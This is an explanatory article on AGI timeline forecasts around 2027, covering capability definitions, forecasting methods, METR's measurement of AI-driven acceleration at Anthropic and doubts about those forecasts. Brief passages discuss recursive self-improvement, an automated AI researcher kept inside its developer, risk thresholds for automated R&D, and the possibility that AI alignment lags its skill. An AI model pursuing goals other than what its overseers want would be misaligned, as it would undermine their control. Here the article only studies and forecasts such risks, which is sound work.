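# AGI around 2027: the forecasts, and whether the economic effects depend on when it is deployed

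## What AGI means and what lies between building it and using it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to build it, and some forecasters expect one of them to succeed around 2027. Workers and firms outside that company might notice within weeks if it sold the system immediately and employers had work ready for it. They might not notice for years if the company kept the system for its own research, or if customers bought it but were slow to change how they work. Much of the disagreement about when they would notice is over facts, such as how fast firms can reorganise, but some comes from differing definitions of AGI. A system can meet some definitions without leaving the company that built it, while others require that the economy has already changed.

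### Definitions by capability and by effect

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition from his earlier *Machines of Loving Grace*. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, from video to mouse and keyboard, and can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

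Nearly all of that concerns what the system can do. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, turns the description into three tests. Powerful AI could do AI research and development with virtually no human help, nearly all the remote scientific work of any single company or laboratory in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. AI that passed these tests might still not do all this work, because there might not be enough computing power to automate every such job at once. Redwood Research guesses that there would be enough to automate somewhat over a quarter of remote white-collar work in America, if companies used it for that and regulation allowed it.

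The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, uses a series of milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Under the definition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what the group means by AGI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AC and SAR definitions depend on the choices of the company that built the system, so a system could meet both without having any outside customers.

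OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This can be read as another capability threshold, lower than TED-AI because it covers most work rather than virtually all of it, but wider because much valuable work is physical. *AGI is not a milestone*, which mainly argues that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects, instead reads the charter as describing a state of the world rather than a property of an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people. Because society will not allow this, no system can do the whole job, however capable it is. The point seems right for any job that requires a licence, a signature or access to patients. It applies less to programming, where a firm can hand over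 an entire task and inspect the result.

Under some definitions, AGI arrives only after AI has been widely adopted. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists two: $100 billion in profits, and 10% growth in world output. The profit figure reportedly comes from OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and the writer Jasmine Sun, in *agi (disambiguation)*, puts it slightly above what Apple earns. A company can't make that much unless people buy its model, and world output won't grow by 10% unless firms change how they work. These definitions leave no gap between AGI and its economic effects, but only because they date AGI from after firms have changed. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree on every event of the next fifteen years and still date AGI a decade apart.

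Capability definitions separate building AGI from using it, which makes them the better choice for asking how long the gap between the two lasts. The separation is not complete. Amodei's list includes ordering materials and directing experiments, and *AGI is not a milestone* objects that these depend on the powers people give a system as well as on its abilities, since somebody has to provide the account, the budget and the authority. OpenAI seems to rely on the term AGI less than it did. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published this year as less about a future AGI and more about the present.

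### Six stages, and one claims handler

A new capability leads to a measurable effect on the economy in six stages: training, internal use, release, adoption, the reorganisation of work, and a visible change in economic statistics. Internal use is use by the company that built the model. Release makes the model available to outsiders, and adoption is their use of it in their work. Deployment covers both release and adoption. An invented example, a claims handler at an insurance company, shows how different the stages look to a worker. The handler reads a report of an accident, checks it against the policy, asks for photographs or estimates, watches for fraud, decides what the insurer owes and authorises the payment. Nearly all of this is cognitive work, so AGI could by definition do it.

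The developer controls training. Shortages of chips, electricity or money can delay it, as can a failed run or a decision to stop for safety reasons. In its 2026 principles, OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments and other developers on serious safety or social problems before going further. The end of training is also less definite than it sounds, because developers keep updating their models. Sun predicts that some company will one day declare that it has AGI, that people will argue over whether the system counts, and that the outside world will look much the same as the day before.

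Internal use can begin at once, since the developer needs nobody's permission to use its own model. The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), centers on this stage. In it, a fictional company uses its newest model to speed up its own AI research while the public has an older one. The stage can last longer if the developer wants to keep a research lead, fears theft or misuse, or lacks the computing power to serve customers. Outsiders may not know how capable the best system is. Redwood Research warns that anyone judging Anthropic's forecast on public evidence could therefore learn late whether it was right. By this stage, the work of the developer's own programmers has changed, but the claims handler's has not.

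Release is again the developer's decision, though a government can delay it and a competitor can speed it up. In *AI 2027*, the company releases its stronger model only after rivals' public models have caught up with its previous one, and a version ten times cheaper follows later that year. If a model costs more per claim than a handler does, the insurer has little reason to use it, even though it is available. If it is cheap enough, the handler can try it at home and salespeople start calling on her employer, but the model still has no access to the claims files and no authority to pay anyone.

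Customers control adoption. The insurer's managers, lawyers, computer department and regulator all have some power to refuse a tool, and claims handlers can quietly ignore one they dislike. *AGI is not a milestone* names four bottlenecks: building useful products, training workers to use them, changing organisations, and establishing laws and norms that let companies proceed. Product development tends to go field by field, since a product that suits claims handling will not suit a law firm. Even in *AI 2027*, where change is much faster, the US Department of Defense signs more and more AI contracts in late 2026 but integrates the systems slowly because of bureaucracy and procurement rules. The insurer begins with claims for cracked windscreens. The AI reads each claim and drafts a decision, and the handler checks it and signs.

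She still has the same job and salary, though. Most of the savings come only with the reorganisation of work, when the insurer lets the AI settle small claims without a signature, moves experienced handlers to disputes and serious injuries, and stops hiring trainees. Managers decide this within limits that regulators, courts, unions and customers set. Someone has to answer for a wrongful refusal, old software has to work with new software, and some claimants will insist on dealing with a person. An AGI could help with parts of this, such as rewriting the software, but people who expect fast effects and people who expect slow ones disagree partly about how much it could help.

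Nobody controls the last stage in the same sense. Statistical agencies measure employment, wages and output after the event, and many insurers have to make similar changes before the effect shows up in national figures. Economists then have to separate the effect of AI from that of a recession or a quiet year for storms. If the displaced handlers soon find other work, unemployment may hardly move. The stages can also overlap, and expectations can affect hiring before AGI exists. An insurer that thinks AGI is a year away may stop hiring trainees today. Usually, though, the employer notices at release, the handler at adoption, and the economist last. METR says more generally that effects on jobs and wages depend on adoption rates and regulatory barriers as well as on how fast capabilities advance.

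### Three things that "AGI in 2027" has meant

A date for AGI means little without a probability, and forecasters have attached at least three kinds of claim to the year 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes two of them. The median arrival date is the date by which a forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of being reached. The modal year is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely.

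These can lie far apart. Imagine someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years and the possibility of never. The most likely year is 2027. The running total, however, passes 50% only in 2030, so that is the median, and this person thinks it four times as likely as not that 2027 will go by without AGI. Real forecasts have the same long tail. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published three personal forecasts for the Automated Coder, a lower threshold than AGI:

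| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

News reports have already misled readers by confusing the mode with the median. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, 2027 was its authors' modal year, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 those medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, then compared the old modal year with new figures that were not modes, as the AI Futures Project complained. Kokotajlo's median had moved back by between two and three years, but the comparison made the delay look longer.

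A conditional forecast, the third kind of claim, gives the chance of an event assuming that something else holds. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To turn this into an unconditional forecast, one also needs the chance of a slowdown. To use invented numbers, if SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, which is slightly less than even. The condition matters here because Lifland and colleagues call in the same post for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development, which would make their assumption false. SAR is also not the same as AGI. TED-AI is, and they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

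Company leaders have been vaguer. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research could not tell from this and similar statements whether the company meant a chance above 50% or just a substantial one, so it used about 50% as a working assumption. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might come in as little as one to two years. He was giving an early date that he took seriously, not his median or most likely date.

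### How wording moved the dates in a survey

Even a careful question can produce dates that are hard to interpret. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers to two questions that look almost alike. The first was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second was when machines could do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither was about when employers would use the machines.

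| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Each 50% date, such as 2047, is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer.

The forecast dates for when machines will be able to do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart. This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. They also found gaps of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, so chance is a poor explanation. The questions differed in some ways. In the question on tasks, but not the one on occupations, respondents were told to assume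 that science would continue without major disruption, so their answers are conditional forecasts. Before the question on occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may lead people to give a later date than they would after reading the phrase "every task".

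The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%; the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the question on tasks, people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadrupled the wait. The survey is now three years old and a poor guide to what AI researchers currently expect, but it is more useful as evidence of how the way a question is asked affects forecasts.

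In the preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that some respondents may have taken the question on occupations to require adoption, despite the instruction. If so, part of the gap between 2047 and 2116 reflects respondents' guesses about how long employers would take to use machines that already worked, but we can't tell from the data how large that part is.

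## The forecasts that put AGI around 2027

### Who named 2027, and for what

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularize the 2027 date. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", defining AGI as models able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. By his estimate, the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms added another threefold, so training became effectively ten times larger each year. He credited this kind of growth with the improvement from GPT-2 in 2019, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4 in 2023, which he compared to a bright high-school student, and he expected a similar jump over the next four years. His growth rates were reasonable estimates, but the argument relies heavily on the comparison with schoolchildren,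 and nobody knows whether the next few tenfold increases will improve ability as much as the last few did.

In March 2025, Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research gave the company some credit for making a prediction but thought it unlikely to come true. It also wished Anthropic had been more precise and had named intermediate steps that outsiders could check along the way. One of Redwood's tests for powerful AI was whether it could do AI research and development with virtually no human help. Early 2027 is now weeks away, and Anthropic's models had not passed that test by the end of October 2026, when METR finished an investigation inside the company.

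*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave the most detailed scenario. During 2027, its fictional company goes from fully automating its coding to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually everything. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median was later, so they thought events would probably run slower than the scenario.

### How one group's dates moved

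The forecasters first moved their dates later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. The forecasters then moved their dates earlier. The table gives median dates for one milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), from the two forecasters who have given a median throughout.

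| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's AC median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April move. After METR improved its measurements and tested new models, Kokotajlo thought the length of task that AI can complete was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5 months. Both had previously assumed 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that winter, also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the length of task he thought an AC would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one.

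The November 2026 update forecasts a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), so its figures are not in the table. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and expected it sooner than his colleagues did. By November, Lifland and colleagues had all moved to the conditional forecast for 2027 quoted earlier. In under three months, Lifland went from giving the easier milestone a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030 to thinking the harder one likely in 2027.

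Other forecasters swung in the same directions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism about short timelines in 2025, then many experts suddenly predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent. It argues that AI changed much less erratically than opinion about it, becoming a bit more useful every month. That is a reason to pay more attention to how a group arrived at its latest date than to the date itself.

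### Extrapolating the time horizon

The oldest of the methods starts from METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the measurement. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs:

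P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t = h. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success varies from one two-hour task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

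To turn this into a date, a forecaster needs the current horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon at which the milestone arrives. The waiting time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, log₂(target ÷ current). METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so this example starts there. If the target is a work year of 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. These take 28 months at four months each, which is close to the recent pace, and 49 months at seven months each, the longer-run pace METR found in its first paper in March 2025.

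METR has since built a harder set of tasks, introduced in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Counting a work week as 40 hours gives a new starting point.

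| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, from May 2026 | 7.0 | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| 40 hours, from November 2026 | 5.6 | 23 months (October 2028) | 40 months (March 2030) |

At 3.6 months per doubling, the second row gives July 2028. None of these dates is in 2027, so to get 2027 from this method, a forecaster has to set a lower target or assume that the doublings speed up.

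Both assumptions have defenders. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would take 21 months instead of 28. After 40 months the formula would give an infinite horizon. That may be realistic, because a system that can do any month-long task might have all the skills it needs for a ten-year task. Lifland and colleagues consider the disagreement over doubling times a serious weakness of the method. They say the same of the uncertainty about which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. The forecast also depends on the required success rate. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, requiring 80% adds 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at four months per doubling.

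METR's measurements are less of a problem for the forecasts than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for METR's uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, so it shifts a forecast by about five months. One possible bias remains untested: if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong as well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different flaw using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold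 increases. Some of the earlier growth was therefore easier to achieve. Current models are far beyond that range, and above it difficulty for AI rises with human time in nearly a straight line on the logarithmic scale METR uses.

### Extrapolating uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred another quantity, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at the leading AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The forecasters assume that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028.

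The forecast date depends little on the uplift assumed at the AC. In the group's fuller model that uplift is nearer 32, and using this figure delays the date by less than four months. The date depends far more on the present uplift, for which the evidence is poor. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees estimated their uplift at 4 on average. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study published in February, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With a present uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the method gives an AC around the end of May 2027. If the uplift is 1.04 and the doubling time is five months, the date moves to the spring of 2030.

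The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's employees. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the latest figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Lifland and colleagues suspect that the employees overestimate their own uplift, but argue that this bias would distort the growth rate much only if it grew over time. A growing bias is plausible, though, because the company's staff are increasingly excited about their own product.

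The group's third method extrapolates revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the forecasters guess how much revenue such a company would have when the AC arrives. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is some evidence for the date, but weaker than three independent results would be, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods and the same model turned them into dates. The group concedes that its existing views may have influenced its choice of inputs, although the forecasters mostly avoided looking at the results beforehand.

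### When research speeds up research

Simple extrapolation assumes that the people building AI keep working in much the same way. The AI Futures Model, the group's main forecasting tool, drops that assumption and runs a loop:

1. The model estimates how much coding the company's engineers and AI agents get through together.
2. It combines this with the computing power available for experiments and with research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, to estimate how fast the company finds better algorithms.
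3. Better algorithms and larger training runs produce a more capable AI.
4. That AI does a larger share of the coding and has better research taste, and the loop begins again.

The loop also bends the uplift curve upwards. If AI does 80% of the coding instantly, engineers still have to do the other 20%, so they can go at most five times faster. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 95% it is twenty. Each additional percentage point of coding that AI takes over raises the limit by more than the one before, until AI does all of it.

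The model assumes that training runs and hiring can't keep growing at their recent rates, which slows progress. Since August, the simulated company has also had to train a new model before it benefits from a new algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters then adjust the output by hand. Lifland moves his AC date later, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and partly because good training data might run short. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of reaching the AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

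A large speed-up in 2026 was very unlikely under the August version of the model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be making overall progress at least 1.7 times faster by November.

### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence of a speed-up in Anthropic's model development that had been considered unlikely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had received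 and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague had checked that person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

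Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look steeper and mean the twofold figure is too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic's models also now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

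Much of the evidence for a steeper trend also depends on models that the public can't use. From released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that argument tenable until METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, which continue the steeper trend.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One candidate is the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures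 and attributed it to these models. A new training technique can speed up progress for a while even if AI did none of the research, and the speedup need not compound. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but researchers reported "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check much of this, including the 80% figure, which matters a great deal to what follows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. However, METR had little reason to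 exaggerate, and its conclusion surprised people close to it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) stresses another finding, that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's own statements support these forecasts. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the highest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a securities filing in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated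 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that Anthropic could have given warning sooner. METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

### From a doubling to 1.7, and from 1.7 to 2027

The twofold pace includes any contribution from non-AI factors, so the forecasters needed to isolate AI's contribution. Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7. METR's figures give about the same result. If AI and other causes multiply each other's effects, and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or 1.74. If the effects add up instead, and the measured pace of 1.9 replaces the rounded 2, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, which makes its contribution 1.72. With METR's low figure of 1.3 in place of 2, the first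 calculation gives 1.23.

A factor of 1.7 in overall progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers a full doubling. AI progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs, so if training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to provide all of the extra progress. To double the total, algorithms must improve three times as fast if they account for half of normal progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they account for two-thirds. Allowing for some doubt about METR's figure, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for this speedup. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

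Researchers need computing power as well as labour to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with progress on algorithms proportional to the square root of each. If computing power stays on its old path, two to three times the progress therefore requires four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so today's uplift has to be higher still, and she settles on about tenfold. Cotra notes that this fits well with the uplift of about twelvefold that Anthropic's staff report, but their figure comes from informal self-reports, and hers would change a lot with different assumptions about computing power. If progress depended on labour alone, for instance, two to three times the labour would be enough.

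Lifland and colleagues estimate that 1.7 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then dated SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out | late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
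| Continue the growth in labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four extend recent trends without including any further speed-up from additional automation, so they are cautious in that respect. The last includes automation and gives the earliest date. However, that date comes from the few, unusual model runs in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November, and nearly all the other runs were discarded. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which makes the recent rise less steep, the date moved later. They do not yet know why the original model was so inaccurate and describe their analysis as highly preliminary.

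The five rows are also less independent than they look. Nearly all of the inputs are one company's benchmark scores or its staff's reports about themselves, and the forecasters name METR's assessment as their biggest source. If METR's estimate is much too high, most of these dates are too early.

### Doubts about the forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* made many predictions for 2025 that can now be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's valuation and AI's effect on the speed of research were also behind the forecast, but OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20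 billion against $18 billion. The coding time horizon was on pace or a third slower, depending on whether it is compared with the output of the project's model or with a graph the project had drawn incorrectly.

They also calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, its year-long takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. With more data, they later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and by August they put it at 70–90%, depending on the measure. At 75%, the automated coder still arrives in mid-2027. The grading is therefore evidence against the scenario's exact dates, but hardly any evidence against an arrival a year or so later. The group graded its own predictions, but they were public and it published the score for each one. A more serious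 limitation is that benchmark scores and valuations can match the forecasts without showing whether AI can take over research.

METR's more directly relevant assessment found that AI could do little alone in the most important parts of training. This is compatible with a twofold pace, because AI can speed researchers up a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people still choose what to try. SAR, however, requires AI to do the research without people, and most of the dates in the table above leave only about a year to reach that point. Extending past improvements in research taste in a straight line assumes that AI will close the remaining gap as steadily as it has improved so far.

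In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Halstead describes a way progress could slow even before the AC. AI's technical skill may grow faster than the soundness of its reasoning and its alignment, meaning how well it pursues what people want. Such weaknesses have already limited uplift, so the trend should partly reflect them. But if good work requires all three qualities, uplift would grow more slowly once reasoning or alignment became the bottleneck.

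A broader objection is that success at coding may not indicate success at other work. METR itself makes much of the case against reading too much into its chart. Its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that can't be scored automatically. The people it times are new to the project, so a task that takes them eight hours might take an experienced employee much less time. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

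Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found that ease of checking matters a lot, even within software. On tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, the 50% horizon seems to be about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks; the author had expected about four times. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it is two or three times shorter. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the current pace, so two people honestly measuring the same model can disagree by that much about how advanced it is.

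METR's newest tests include tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have improved most at mathematics and coding, partly because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the result.

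Those who expect AGI soon have two answers. First, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels. A field where horizons are a hundred times shorter is then 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months each, which would delay AGI, but not by decades. Second, the forecasts depend on AI becoming good at AI research, not on coding being representative of all work. In these forecasts, automated researchers then find ways to train the remaining skills. The main dispute is therefore over research judgement, where the evidence conflicts. Halstead counters the poor results on designing evaluations with preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though those tests too used tasks with verifiable answers.

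### Dates from other forecasters

People outside the AI Futures Project also now expect AGI sooner than they did. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that fully automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large breakthrough that broke the existing trend. The later post on easily checked software tasks reports an update towards faster progress in 2026 and says the earlier expectations were wrong. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and found that its model Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His result uses the same company's data as the forecasts above, so it adds little independent support. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which she presents as naive, gives an even earlier date, with superintelligence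 within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, interprets METR's findings much as Cotra does. A naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, less than a year away. He changed his view only slightly because he had already expected rapid acceleration, and he acknowledges that METR's estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

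Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, has long asked when the first general AI system will arrive. In December 2024 its members gave a 25% chance of one by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Those figures are two years old and don't reflect members' reactions to METR's assessment, so they serve only as a baseline. The question's criteria are also stricter than most of the milestones above. A single system has to pass a long Turing test, score well on academic and programming questions, and assemble a model car from its parts. Its developer also has to announce it publicly, so an automated researcher kept inside the company that built it would not count.

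## The view that AGI matters first inside the company that builds it

*AI 2027* centres on an automated AI researcher that never leaves its developer's data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors think a company with such a system would gain more by using it for AI research than by selling it. AI could then pass the human level while offices and factories elsewhere carried on much as before. The economy would change later and very quickly, because the AI that reached it would be far more capable than AGI. One can accept that companies will hold back their best models but doubt that superintelligence would rebuild industry within a year or so, and Alexander comes close to that position.

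### Why a company would keep its best model

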